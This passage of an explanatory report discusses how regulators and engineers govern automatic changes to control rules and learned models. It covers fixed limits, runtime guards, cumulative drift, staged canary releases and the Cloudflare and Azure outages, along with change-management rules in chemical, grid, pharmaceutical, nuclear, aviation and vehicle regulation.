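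Article 15(4) also applies while a system is in use. It requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the input for later operation. For example, if radiologists look closely only at scans the software has flagged, the cases it misses are recorded as healthy, and a version retrained on those records learns to miss them too. Checking each update against a numerical limit would not reveal this if the test data came from the same records.

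Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the risk. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The article concerns a system's operation and does not require a person to approve each update, so a provider could comply while letting pre-determined changes take effect automatically.

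The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU product law already covers, such as medical devices.

Medical devices also fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whose rules on significant changes do not fully match the AI Act's. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell devices with a model that never changes, even though its accuracy can decline as patients and clinical practice change. The reform would add PCCPs to the Regulation. As in the United States, they would help only with changes that a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies.

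### Runtime guards

A plan's limits determine which rules may enter service, while a runtime guard restricts what any rule can do once it is there, whether it arrived through the plan, by mistake or through an attack. They therefore protect against different failures. The tank's plan would exclude the 95% rule, but if a software fault installed that rule anyway, the tank's guard at 93% would still prevent the overflow.

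A guard has to act early enough for its action to work. For the tank, that means by 94% at the latest, and a careful engineer would set the guard lower. The guard should also have its own level sensor, because if it shares the rule's sensor and that sensor is faulty, both will fail at the same moment.

A guard set at 88% would make the tank very safe, but the plant would lose the capacity the model was meant to gain. A guard can also hide a faulty rule, because if it closes the valves every day, the peaks on the operator's screen look normal. Operators should therefore treat a guard that acts often as a reason to withdraw the rule.

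Limits and guards can replace approval of individual recommendations, as they did in Google's data centres. DeepMind, the Google company that developed the learned cooling system, reported in 2018 that operators had found carrying out the recommendations themselves took too much effort and supervision. Once the system controlled the cooling directly, it chose its own actions every five minutes, within safety constraints that the operators had defined.

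The AI system then checked each action against the operators' constraints, and the data centre's local control system checked it again before carrying it out. The AI system also discarded actions whose effects it predicted with low confidence. Operators could switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time. DeepMind reported that energy savings rose from about 12% to about 30% over the first months as the system gathered data.

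Those savings were the company's own figures for an early period, and they describe Google's cooling as it was in 2018. The case is still useful because people kept making decisions after they stopped approving each action, by choosing the constraints. Data-centre cooling suits this approach because temperature is easy to measure, a room full of servers usually warms slowly enough for conventional controls to recover, and those controls were already in place.

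### Insulin dosing

Insulin is a harder case because too much and too little can both be dangerous, so no single action is safe for every patient at every moment. A guard that caps every dose protects against low blood glucose, but one that withholds insulin for too long can let glucose rise to a harmful level.

Insulin pumps for people with type 1 diabetes traditionally rely on settings such as a background insulin rate and a dose for each portion of carbohydrate. Clinicians revise these settings from time to time. The ADVICE4U trial, which Nimri and colleagues published in 2020, tested whether software could guide the revisions as effectively as specialist doctors. It randomly assigned 108 people aged 10 to 21 to have their settings adjusted with guidance from either the software or the doctors every three weeks for six months. Clinicians approved the software's recommendations before patients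 used them.

Patients in the software group spent 50.2% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 51.6% in the doctors' group. The difference met the trial's standard for "no worse". Dangerously low readings were rare in both groups, at 1.3% and 1.0%. The result supports machine-generated proposals with a clinician's approval, but it does not show how much the approval contributed, because the trial had no group in which the software's changes took effect without approval.

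Other devices adapt by themselves. In *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), the Bionic Pancreas Research Group tested one that starts from the patient's body weight and keeps adjusting its own dosing, so clinicians don't set a background rate. Over 13 weeks, average glycated haemoglobin, a measure of long-term glucose, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% among its users and stayed at 7.7% in a group that continued standard care. Severe low-glucose episodes were more frequent with the device, at 17.7 per 100 patient-years against 10.8, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

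Comparing the two trials cannot show whether approval is necessary. They enrolled different patients and used different comparison groups, and the second device also controlled insulin from minute to minute, which the ADVICE4U software did not. The trials do show that the frequency of changes affects which arrangement is practical. A clinician can approve new settings every three weeks, but a device that adjusts its dosing throughout the day needs limits that someone has examined beforehand and a clinician who reviews the results later.

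### Cumulative drift

A series of small changes can defeat a badly written limit. Suppose the tank's plan allows any change of up to 0.5 points from the version in force. Ten changes of 0.5 points move the closing level from 90% to 95%, and each complies. The eighth takes it to 94%, where the peak just reaches the brim. The ninth causes an overflow at full inflow.

The remedy is to measure each change from the original version. If the plan allows no more than 2 points above the original 90%, the first four increases take effect and the fifth goes to a person. The reviewer may decide that a higher level is safe and set a new starting point, but the starting point should move only with someone's approval.

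The same problem affects tests of performance. Suppose a diagnostic model finds 90% of cases, and the plan accepts any new version that finds at most two percentage points fewer than the last. After five updates, the model could be finding only 80%, even though every update passed. If each version were compared with the original instead, the same margin would keep the model from falling below 88%. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the concern that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed.

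The FDA's guidance addresses this by asking companies to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. The second comparison helps protect the gains from earlier updates. If updates had raised the diagnostic model from 90% to 95%, a new version that found only 89% would pass a test against the original, despite being six points worse than the version it replaced. The update to Fibresolve had to pass both kinds of comparison.

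The FDA applies a similar principle when comparing products. On the 510(k) route, a company claiming equivalence to a device with a PCCP must compare its own device with the version the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan. A later version can serve as the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission. China's regulator likewise measures changes from retraining against the last registered version, but its test of statistical significance can miss even a large decline in performance when the test set is small.

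Fixed reference points do not help when the surroundings change. The new pumps that made the tank's guard unsafe would also cause an overflow at a closing level of 92%, even though the rule had always stayed within its limits. In a hospital, a new scanner or a different mix of patients can likewise make a model unsafe when nobody has altered it. Someone therefore has to list the assumptions behind the limits, check them periodically, and suspend permission to make automatic changes if one no longer holds.

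## The case for automated tests and staged release in place of approval

Approving limits in advance helps only with changes that someone foresaw. Software reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, instead let almost any change go ahead if it passes automated tests. They release it to a small part of the system first and have software reverse it if something goes wrong. They argue that many small changes handled this way do less harm than a few large ones that wait for a committee's approval.

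Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on release methods, reports that new software versions and new settings trigger most of the company's incidents. It recommends releasing more often so that each release contains fewer changes. Engineers know what to reverse if a release with one change fails, but if a release with 30 changes fails, they must either search for the faulty one or give up the other 29 as well. Surveys by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, found no evidence that approval by outside boards lowers the rate of failed changes.

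Frequent releases have a drawback too. *Continuous Integration, Delivery and Deployment*, a 2017 research review, cites work suggesting that they can make errors harder to diagnose during occasional operations such as upgrades. If ten releases are in progress when a service fails, any of them could be the cause. Google's engineers therefore advise testing only one release at a time on live traffic.

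The other main argument is that a rule meant to block an ongoing attack or fraud loses value while it waits for approval. If criminals spend two hours testing stolen card numbers on a shop's website, a blocking rule that a reviewer approves after three hours comes too late to stop them. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, therefore refreshes part of its bot detection every five minutes, too often for anyone to approve each version.

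But staged release also takes time, so the argument from speed counts against it as well as against approval. Microsoft's Azure Front Door, a service similar to Cloudflare's, updates its attack signatures daily. According to Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, these updates pass through several stages, with more than 12 hours of observation. Microsoft accepts this delay even though it faces the same kinds of attacker as Cloudflare. Whether speed is worth the risk depends on how much damage an attack does each hour, compared with the damage a faulty rule would do if it reached every customer at once.

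### From the first test to full release

Automated checks run before the change reaches the live system. They might confirm that a file has the right format and size or, for the invented tank, that the calculated peak at full inflow stays below 98%. These checks catch many defects, but some appear only under real load and with real data (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026, *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*).

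The new version then runs in shadow mode on a copy of live traffic. Google's engineers warn that the new and current versions may still affect each other. If they share a cache, for example, the new version may find answers that the current one has already fetched, and so look faster than it is.

Control rules are also difficult to test in shadow mode, because a rule's actions change the readings it receives next. At full inflow, the tank's proposed 95% rule would send its closing command ten seconds after the current 90% rule. The log would show the ten-second difference but no overflow, because the current rule would already have prevented one. At the lower inflow of 0.2 points a second, the level would peak at 92.4%, so the proposed rule would never send a command. To judge safety from this log, an engineer has to calculate what would have happened if the proposed rule had been in control.

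The next step is a canary release. In Google's worked example, the canary receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of those requests, so only 1% of all requests fail, instead of the 20% that would fail in a full release. An extra 1% might be hard to notice in the overall figures, so software compares the canary with a control group running the old version at the same time. Comparing the whole system before and after a change is less reliable, because traffic differs between Sunday and Monday even without a change.

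Engineers can also misread the comparison by testing it repeatedly. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how developers at Netflix would repeat a statistical test during a canary, hoping to catch faults early. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if people run it once. Checking the accumulating data ten times at even intervals raises it to about 19%. The paper uses sequential tests, which limit the false-alarm rate however often engineers check, so the software can stop a release as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

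Their tests also compare the whole range of results instead of the average. A new version of Netflix's software could leave the average wait for a film unchanged but make a few viewers wait far longer. The tank's engineers would have the same problem with averages, since one overflow among hundreds of ordinary fillings would barely change the average.

If the canary passes, the release widens in steps, with a wait after each. According to AWS's account of its own practice, quoted by the code-review toolmaker Graphite, a typical release waits at least an hour after the first machine, at least 12 hours after the first group of regions, and two to four hours after each later group. AWS may also require a minimum number of requests before the release continues, so that a period with little traffic does not count as a successful test.

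If a check fails at any stage, the release software returns the affected machines to the old version, or pauses the release and alerts an engineer. At Meta, every change to code or settings in the live system must pass such checks, and most failures lead to automatic rollback.

### Who sets the stop thresholds

Software can measure a 2% rise in errors, but a person has to decide whether 2% is too much. At Cloudflare, the team that owns a service defines what counts as success or failure, how the release widens, and what happens if it fails. The release tool Spinnaker scores each canary, and its *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 and experimenting with the mark for each application.

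A well-chosen threshold can expose a dangerous rule before it does any harm. Suppose the tank's engineers set the release to stop if the canary tank overflows. The 95% rule would stay in force until the first full inflow made the tank spill. An engineer who knows that the level never exceeds 96% under the current rule could set the stop at 97% instead. Even at the quieter inflow, the level peaks at 97.4% under the 95% rule, so the release would stop at the first ordinary filling. Choosing this threshold requires the same knowledge of the tank that made a human reviewer valuable.

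Thresholds can also be too strict and cause false alarms. Engineers stop investigating alarms that are usually false, and may eventually remove the check. KL and colleagues report that Meta reduced false alarms from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year, partly by letting engineers try each proposed check on 30 days of past data. They also found that most teams never changed the default checks, so for many services the people who wrote the defaults had in effect decided what counted as harm.

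*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes Google's attempt to have software learn what was normal from the results of earlier releases. The system judged hundreds of thousands of changes a day at the time. If an engineer kept retrying a release that the system had rejected, the system could eventually learn to treat the dangerous behaviour as normal. Some engineers ignored a failed canary and released a broken version.

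An automatic stop protects a system only if people cannot easily bypass it. On 9 October 2025, Azure Front Door had already blocked a faulty piece of customer data when engineers bypassed the protection during a manual clean-up. The fault then disrupted service, mainly in Europe and Africa. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* advises against manual emergency procedures that skip steps.

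People also choose where to release a change first. Cloudflare now starts some releases with customers on its free service, so those customers bear more of the risk. At a site with many tanks, engineers might start with the tank that has the largest spill basin.

### What a canary can find

The 97% threshold works because warning signs appear in the tank on ordinary days. Without early signs, a canary can reveal a fault only when the dangerous condition itself occurs. If that condition arises at random about once a month in each tank, the probability of it occurring in one tank in one day is 1 − e^(−1/30), or about 3%.

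The probability that the condition arises at least once in N tank-days is 1 − e^(−N/30). It reaches 95% at about 90 tank-days (30 × ln 20), which engineers could get by watching one tank for three months or nine tanks for ten days. If the condition arose only once a year per tank, they would need about 1,100 tank-days. If it arose ten times a day, watching one tank for about seven hours would be enough. Staged release therefore takes longer to find rare faults than common ones.

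A clean result is also limited evidence of safety. After 90 tank-days without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that failures occur no more than about once every 30 tank-days. At that upper limit, a site with 40 tanks would average more than one overflow a day.

The calculation assumes that the tanks meet the dangerous condition independently. If full inflow follows heavy rain, all of them meet it on the same day, and watching 90 tanks on one dry day reveals no more than watching one. The engineers then need to run the trial for longer rather than add tanks. Similarly, many software performance faults appear only at busy times, so a canary that runs overnight can miss them.

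A small canary may also miss faults that arise when many units change together. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes an incident that ended on 1 October 2026. A gradual update of network gateways had resumed across several regions, which increased requests to the service that managed the gateways in each region until it could no longer handle management operations reliably. Updating one gateway would probably have added too little load to reveal the problem.

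Companies that use canaries report large benefits. The navigation company Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to *Canary analysis* by Davidovich and Chamley. Davidovič and Beyer write that Google's system had probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and that groups without it had noticeably more of them, though this may be partly because more careful teams adopted it first. Google considered measuring the effect by ignoring some failed checks, but expected outages to vary too much for a clear answer.

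None of these figures compares automated release with human approval. Google's engineers also list enforced peer review as a benefit of automation, so a colleague may already have read a change before its canary begins. The companies' record therefore supports adding staged release to review more than it supports replacing review.

### The Cloudflare outages

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 involved a change that no one had reviewed or tested in a canary release. The company uses a machine-learning model to score each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file that lists its features, the request characteristics it uses. A database query regenerated this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each version rapidly to its whole network to keep up with attackers.

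According to the account Cloudflare (2025) published on the day of the outage, engineers changed the database's access permissions at 11:05 UTC, which caused the query to return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, but it now listed more than the software's limit of 200. The software checked the number of features but had no safe fallback for a file that failed the check, so it crashed.

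Customers began to see errors at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem three minutes later. Engineers did not stop the distribution of new files until 14:24, or restore a good one across the network until 14:30. They were slow partly because the database change was rolling out gradually, so some runs of the query produced a good file and others a bad one. The network kept failing and recovering, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. The gradual rollout of the database change did not protect customers, because the resulting file still went everywhere at once. If the file had gone to a few machines first, only those machines would have failed, which would have pointed to the cause.

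An older version of the software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots turned away real visitors. A canary that checked only for server errors would have missed this.

Human approval would probably not have prevented the outage. Nobody could have read 288 files a day carefully, and a reviewer of the database change would have had to know that a bot-detection query depended on the old permissions. A simple automatic check that rejected oversized files and kept the previous file would have been enough to prevent it.

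Cloudflare's outage on 5 December 2025 lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers were gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger buffer. Because the tool had no effect on customers' traffic, the engineers switched it off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. Switching it off exposed an old programming error, and requests began to fail.

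In December, unlike in November, people had chosen the change, considered it harmless and followed the standard procedure. The outage supports the strict view's premise that dangerous changes are hard to recognise in advance, but it also shows that this premise can justify staging every change, including those people have approved.

Two weeks later, Cloudflare promised in *Code Orange* (2025) to release settings as carefully as it released software. It acknowledged that near-instant changes to the whole network are often useful but "rarely necessary". It had begun planning such improvements after the November outage but had not finished them by December.

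Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, announced the end of this work. Most internal settings changes now go out in stages, with monitoring and automatic rollback. If the software cannot read a new bot-detection file, it continues with the old one, or lets traffic through if no old file is available. Cloudflare says these measures would have prevented both outages, which is plausible for those particular faults. The company also uses AI to check all its code against a set of engineering rules, and a person must do an extra review when the AI finds a possible breach.

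### Where the approach works

Large online services suit staged release unusually well. They run on thousands of similar machines, so a few can serve as the canary and others as the control group. Most faults appear within minutes, and a failed web page usually does little irreversible harm. A chemical plant may have only one reactor of a given type, so its engineers have no control group. They can only compare the reactor's performance before and after a change, and the raw materials or the weather may also have changed between the two periods.

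Delayed faults can pass through staged release undetected, even on a large network. On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration passed every stage of Azure Front Door's release process. Tiwari and colleagues explain that a clean-up task caused a crash only after the health checks had passed. By then the system had saved the faulty configuration as its "last known good" copy. InfoQ (2025) reports that the disruption lasted nearly nine hours.

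Microsoft has since changed the processing so that this kind of fault appears within ten seconds at each stage. It also lengthened the whole release, which used to take five to ten minutes, to about 45 minutes. Longer waits help only if they exceed the time a fault takes to appear. If a new control rule wears out a valve over a year, a week-long canary release will not reveal the problem.

For retrained models, *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that conditions may still be shifting during the canary, and that the shift that prompted the retraining may have corrupted the new model. Suppose the tank's level sensor drifts until it reads two points too low. A model retrained on its readings learns from false levels, and a canary that relies on the same sensor will show peaks two points below the real ones.

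In *The Overlooked Industrial AI Race*, Foster (2026) recommends canary releases and rollback as standard practice for industrial AI. He would still leave hard limits and safety interlocks to fixed, certified control systems.

A canary limits how many units a faulty change can harm, but it deliberately exposes the first ones to that harm. One overflow among 40 tanks may be an acceptable way to discover a fault if the tanks hold water. But even one overflow of acid could injure someone, so with acid the engineers need to find the fault before the canary begins.

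## Which changes need prior review in industry, energy and transport

Companies that run chemical plants, power grids and reactors, or that build aircraft and cars, had rules for altering their equipment long before machines could propose alterations. These rules generally make no exception for machine-generated changes. Some regulators decide whether a change needs prior review by the part of the system being changed, and others by the effect the change would have.

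"Review" can mean that a regulator approves the change, or that the company assesses and authorises it under its own written procedure. Many changes that never reach a regulator still need somebody at the company to assess them before they take effect.

### Chemical plants

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates plants where a chemical release could kill many people at once. Its 1992 standard, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119), covers processes that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or reactive chemicals, and most processes with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid in one place.

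Paragraph (l) requires the employer to have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect a covered process. It exempts only a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. A fitter can swap a worn valve for another of the same specification without going through management of change. If the new valve closes faster than the specification allows, the exemption does not apply, even if the valve is considered better.

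The rule does not define "change", but OSHA (1996) stated in a letter that even a modification too minor to alter the plant's safety documents must go through management of change unless it is a replacement in kind. Such a modification is exempt only from the pre-startup safety review, a separate check before hazardous chemicals enter new or significantly modified equipment.

Before any change, the employer's procedures must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last, and who has to authorise it. Process operators, along with maintenance and contract workers whose tasks the change affects, must learn about it and be trained in it before the affected part of the process starts up.

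Employers decide on individual changes without OSHA approval, and their own procedures determine who authorises them. The rule does not require the authoriser to be a person, probably because nobody in 1992 had a reason to specify it. It also contains no reference to AI. An employer who let software authorise changes would still have to show that the safety effects were assessed first.

### The tank's closing level under the OSHA rule

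Suppose the example tank holds more than the threshold quantity of one of the listed toxic liquids. The rule would not cover a tank of water or, in general, a tank that only stores a flammable liquid at atmospheric pressure, below its boiling point and without chilling. The model proposes to start closing the valves at 95% instead of 90%.

The best evidence that this counts as a change under the rule comes from the documents the rule requires the employer to keep. A production manager might object that nobody is replacing a valve or adding a pipe, and that operators adjust numbers all day.

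One set of documents, on the technology of the process, must include the maximum intended inventory, which is the most material the process should ever hold, and the safe upper and lower limits for "such items as temperatures, pressures, flows or compositions". Liquid level is not among the examples, but "such items as" indicates that the list is not exhaustive. Under the 90% rule, the tank holds at most 96% of its capacity. If the documents give 96% as the maximum intended inventory, a closing level of 95% contradicts them, because the calculated peak is 101%.

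Another set describes the equipment, including safety systems such as interlocks (devices that block or force an action when a specified condition occurs). If an interlock set at 90% closes the valves, changing that number alters a safety system. The operating procedures must also give the operating limits and the consequences of exceeding them. An operator whose instructions still showed 90% would have the wrong figure in an emergency. The same number can therefore appear in the plant's records on technology, equipment and procedures.

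The manager can't use the exemption for a replacement in kind. A closing level of 95% fails the design specification whether the specification sets the level at 90% or requires only that the valves close in time to prevent an overflow. A closing level of 92%, with its peak of 98%, would meet the second wording, and the manager could then argue for the exemption. How many later changes are exempt from review therefore depends partly on how the engineers worded the specification years before.

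The proposal now goes through the five matters. Its technical basis is the model's record of ordinary fillings, in which closing at 95% gives a peak of 97.4%, but that record covers only slow inflow. The assessment of safety effects must also consider full inflow, at which closing at 95% causes a toxic spill. A competent assessor would therefore not let the proposal go further.

A proposal of 91% could proceed further through review, because the tank level would peak at 97%. The employer would decide whether the new level was permanent or a trial with an end date, correct the operating instructions, and get any authorisation its procedure requires. If the recorded maximum inventory rose from 96% to 97%, the employer would have to update the safety documents, which would also require a pre-startup safety review. The operators would need training before the tank restarted under the new level.

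That last duty is hard to meet when a model proposes a new level every night. One solution would be to assess a range of levels once. For example, the documents might already allow closing levels from 85% to 92%, with a peak of no more than 98%, and the operators might have trained for the whole range. A move from 90% to 91% would then not change any limit or instruction, and would look like ordinary operation. Nothing in paragraph (l) clearly forbids this, but it is an interpretation of the text, not an OSHA ruling. It would also be hard to extend to a rewritten program.

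The rule requires the employer to have procedures for correcting deviations and for emergency shutdown, with qualified operators responsible for the shutdown. The employer therefore needs a way to reach a safe state, but the rule does not explicitly require the ability to roll back a change. It also does not require the employer to try a change on a test system or keep the earlier version.

Protective equipment may come under a further standard. A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that acts when a process becomes dangerous. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes a 2004 industry standard, ANSI/ISA-84.00.01, which calls for procedures to document, review and approve any change to such a system except a like-for-like one. The tank's runtime guard, which starts to close the valves at 93%, could well be a system of this kind. Its threshold would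 then be harder to change than the control rule's. This is sensible because the guard exists to catch mistakes in the rule.

### The US power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid and the larger power stations. They become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. One of these standards, CIP-010 (currently CIP-010-4), covers changes to the computer systems the grid depends on.

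For its more important systems, a grid company keeps a baseline, which is a record of the operating system or firmware, other installed software, open network ports and security patches. The company must authorise and document any change that departs from the baseline. Beforehand, it identifies which security controls the change might affect, and afterwards it checks that they still work. For systems with the highest potential impact, it must also test the change in advance where technically feasible. The standard does not require the company to be able to restore the earlier configuration.

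This trigger depends on a list of baseline items, and a control rule can change without altering any of them. A new version of a control program would normally count as a change to the installed software. But if a power station had a fuel tank like the invented one, and a model raised the level at which its valves close from 90% to 95% within the same program, every baseline item could stay the same. CIP-010 is a security standard that helps a company notice tampering and weakened defences. It does not check whether the valves close early enough. A company could comply with it fully and still have no review of machine-generated setpoints, unless another rule or its own procedures required one.

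For the highest-impact systems, companies must also check for changes from the baseline at least every 35 days and investigate any unauthorised ones. That interval suits software that people update occasionally, but a control policy retrained daily could go through 35 versions between checks.

NERC has already had to revise the standard for faster-changing systems, though because of virtualisation rather than AI. Virtualisation lets several software "computers" share one physical machine, and operators can create or move them within minutes. FERC approved the revised standards in Order No. 919, which took effect on 26 May 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) names CIP-010 as one of the two standards with the most important operational changes. *Securing Tomorrow's Grid*, a commentary on the proposals, describes a shift from updating rigid baselines to authorising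 changes.

Grid companies have time to prepare for the new version, CIP-010-5, which becomes mandatory in the first calendar quarter that begins at least 24 months after the order took effect. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the date as 1 April 2028, but that is less than 24 months after late May 2026. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* gives 1 July 2028, which fits the rule.

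### Medicines manufacturing

European medicine factories work under good manufacturing practice (GMP), a body of rules and guidance on making products of consistent quality. Its Annex 11 allows manufacturers to change a computerised system, including its configuration, only in a controlled way and under a defined procedure. A new setpoint changes the configuration, so this requirement applies regardless of the size of the change, much as the OSHA rule does. The manufacturer runs the procedure, and inspectors can examine the records later.

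Annex 11 dates from 2011, and as European Pharmaceutical Review points out, its drafters did not have machine learning in mind. In July 2025 European regulators published a draft Annex 22 to supplement it. PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, has also published the draft text. The draft applies to models that learned from data and directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only static models, which do not adapt while in use.

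According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the draft stated that adaptive and probabilistic models, including large language models, should not be used in critical applications. A factory could use a language model for less critical work, but it should not let a model that adjusts itself during use decide whether to reject a batch.

A static model can still change, because the manufacturer can retrain it and install the result. Under the draft's change control, the manufacturer must assess any change to the model, the system around it or the process it serves, and either test the model again or justify not doing so. The duty also covers the physical objects the model takes as input, so a new shape of glass vial could require retesting an inspection model that nobody had altered. A similar duty for the tank would have covered the new pumps, which made its guard unsafe without any change to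 the guard.

GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that respondents to the consultation objected to the exclusion of adaptive models. They asked regulators to consider how critical each use was rather than prohibit particular technologies. The argument for excluding adaptive models is that a model that keeps learning has no fixed version to test. But the objectors also have a point, because "adaptive" covers very different models. An adaptive model that adjusts a single offset within a narrow range is easier to check than a frozen model with millions of parameters, yet the draft would exclude only the adaptive one.

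The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reconsidering the exclusion and scheduled a two-day workshop on the annex for 30 June and 1 July 2026. No final text had replaced the draft by August 2026, according to *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a guide from IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug makers. Until one does, Annex 11 remains the applicable guidance.

### Nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have the most elaborate test of a change's effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each plant based on a safety analysis report, in which the owner describes the plant and shows how it would withstand various accidents. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), sets out when the owner may depart from that description without asking the NRC.

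The section defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. A new control rule can fit this definition even if no equipment changes. The owner must then obtain a licence amendment before going ahead if the change would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report evaluates, or in its consequences;
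- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction of equipment important to safety, or in its consequences;
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result from those in the report;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from a method of evaluation used in the safety analysis.

The regulation splits these into eight criteria, and a change that meets any one of them requires a licence amendment. An amendment is also required if the change affects the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. The owner can make any other change without an amendment, but must keep a written evaluation explaining why none was needed. At least every 24 months, the owner sends the NRC a brief description of these changes with a summary of each evaluation.

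If the invented tank stood in a nuclear plant, its safety report might describe valves that start to close at 90% and treat an overflow onto nearby pumps as an unlikely malfunction. Raising the closing level to 95% would make the tank overflow at every full inflow. That is far more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of the malfunction, so the owner would need a licence amendment. Lowering the level to 88% would reduce the peak to 94% and might meet none of the criteria for an amendment. But if the plant relied on the tank for emergency cooling water, having less water could be the greater danger, and the same change might need approval. If the licence itself set the closing level at 90%, the owner would need an amendment to raise or lower it.

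Section 50.59 does not mention AI, so the owner would have to evaluate an optimiser's proposal like any other. This could be difficult for a learned policy. An engineer can usually list the ways a valve might fail, but it is much harder to show that retraining a policy has not introduced a possible malfunction with a new result, because no one may know what the policy would do with readings unlike those in its training data.

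The section also seems to allow cumulative drift. It treats changes the owner has already made under section 50.59 as part of the safety report, so on that wording the owner compares each new change with the plant as already altered. The fixed limits for the barriers and in the licence restrict this drift, and the NRC can see a trend in the regular reports, but only after the changes have been made.

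NRC (2026) announced a large package of proposed reforms on 1 July, including two amendments to this section. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* explains both. The first would let owners use numerical risk estimates to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in accident frequency or the likelihood of a malfunction. The main estimates would be the frequencies of reactor core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. Owners would need a risk model that covers the change and that the NRC has accepted in an earlier application. They would also have to preserve safety margins and independent layers of protection. The other criteria would not change, and owners could still rely on engineering judgement.

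The second amendment concerns methods of evaluation. At present, if an owner wants to replace the calculation behind a safety analysis with a different method, the NRC must have approved that method for the purpose. This would apply to a learned model that replaced the simple sum used to predict the tank's peak levels, even if the valves stayed the same. Under the proposal, the NRC could approve a programme for testing such models and measuring their uncertainty. The owner could then revise a method without returning to the NRC if the revision met the programme's criteria.

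This is advance approval of a procedure, which the NRC describes as a shift from evaluating each model to evaluating the process owners use to establish that models are credible. It cites the FDA as the most prominent example of a regulator making a similar shift. The NRC rejects a single generic programme and would require one tailored to each evaluation method.

The proposal could indirectly affect changes to a reactor's controls, though it would not let software make them by itself. An owner uses these methods to judge whether a change to the plant is harmless. If a revised method underestimated a peak, the owner might wrongly conclude that a new closing level needed no license amendment. Both the revised method and the new level would then take effect without prior NRC review.

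### Aircraft

Aviation regulators certify aircraft designs, and a manufacturer that wants to change a certified design must first classify the change as minor or major. Under the rules that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) administers, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. EASA generally approves major changes itself, while a suitably authorised design organisation can approve minor ones. In both cases, someone must show that the changed aircraft still meets the certification requirements. New flight-control software could fall into either class, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

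EASA is drafting rules for AI. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, opened for comment in November 2025. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2), including systems built with supervised and unsupervised learning (Aviación al Día, *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, 2025). Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to each area of aviation.

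A companion document, the proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. According to EASA, it also explores Level 3, or "advanced automation", in which the human user may be at a distance or not present at all. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still presented both documents as proposals.

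These categories do not determine whether a model may continue to learn after it enters service. "Supervised" and "reinforcement" describe how developers train a model, and developers can freeze either kind before it flies. The levels describe how people and AI share the work during a flight. A pilot can override a Level 2 system's actions without having approved the version of the model on board or knowing that it has changed.

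The existing rules on design changes fit frozen models better than models that change themselves, because they require someone to classify each change before it flies. If a model changed itself between flights, there would be no time to do this. EASA could approve a permitted range of behaviour as part of the original design, but it would then need a way to show that the model could not leave that range.

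### Road vehicles

Cars receive new software far more often than aircraft do, often over a mobile network. UN Regulation No. 156, which the United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted in 2020, governs these updates in the countries that apply it, including those of the European Union. The regulation defines software updates to include changes to configuration parameters, so sending cars even one new parameter value counts as an update.

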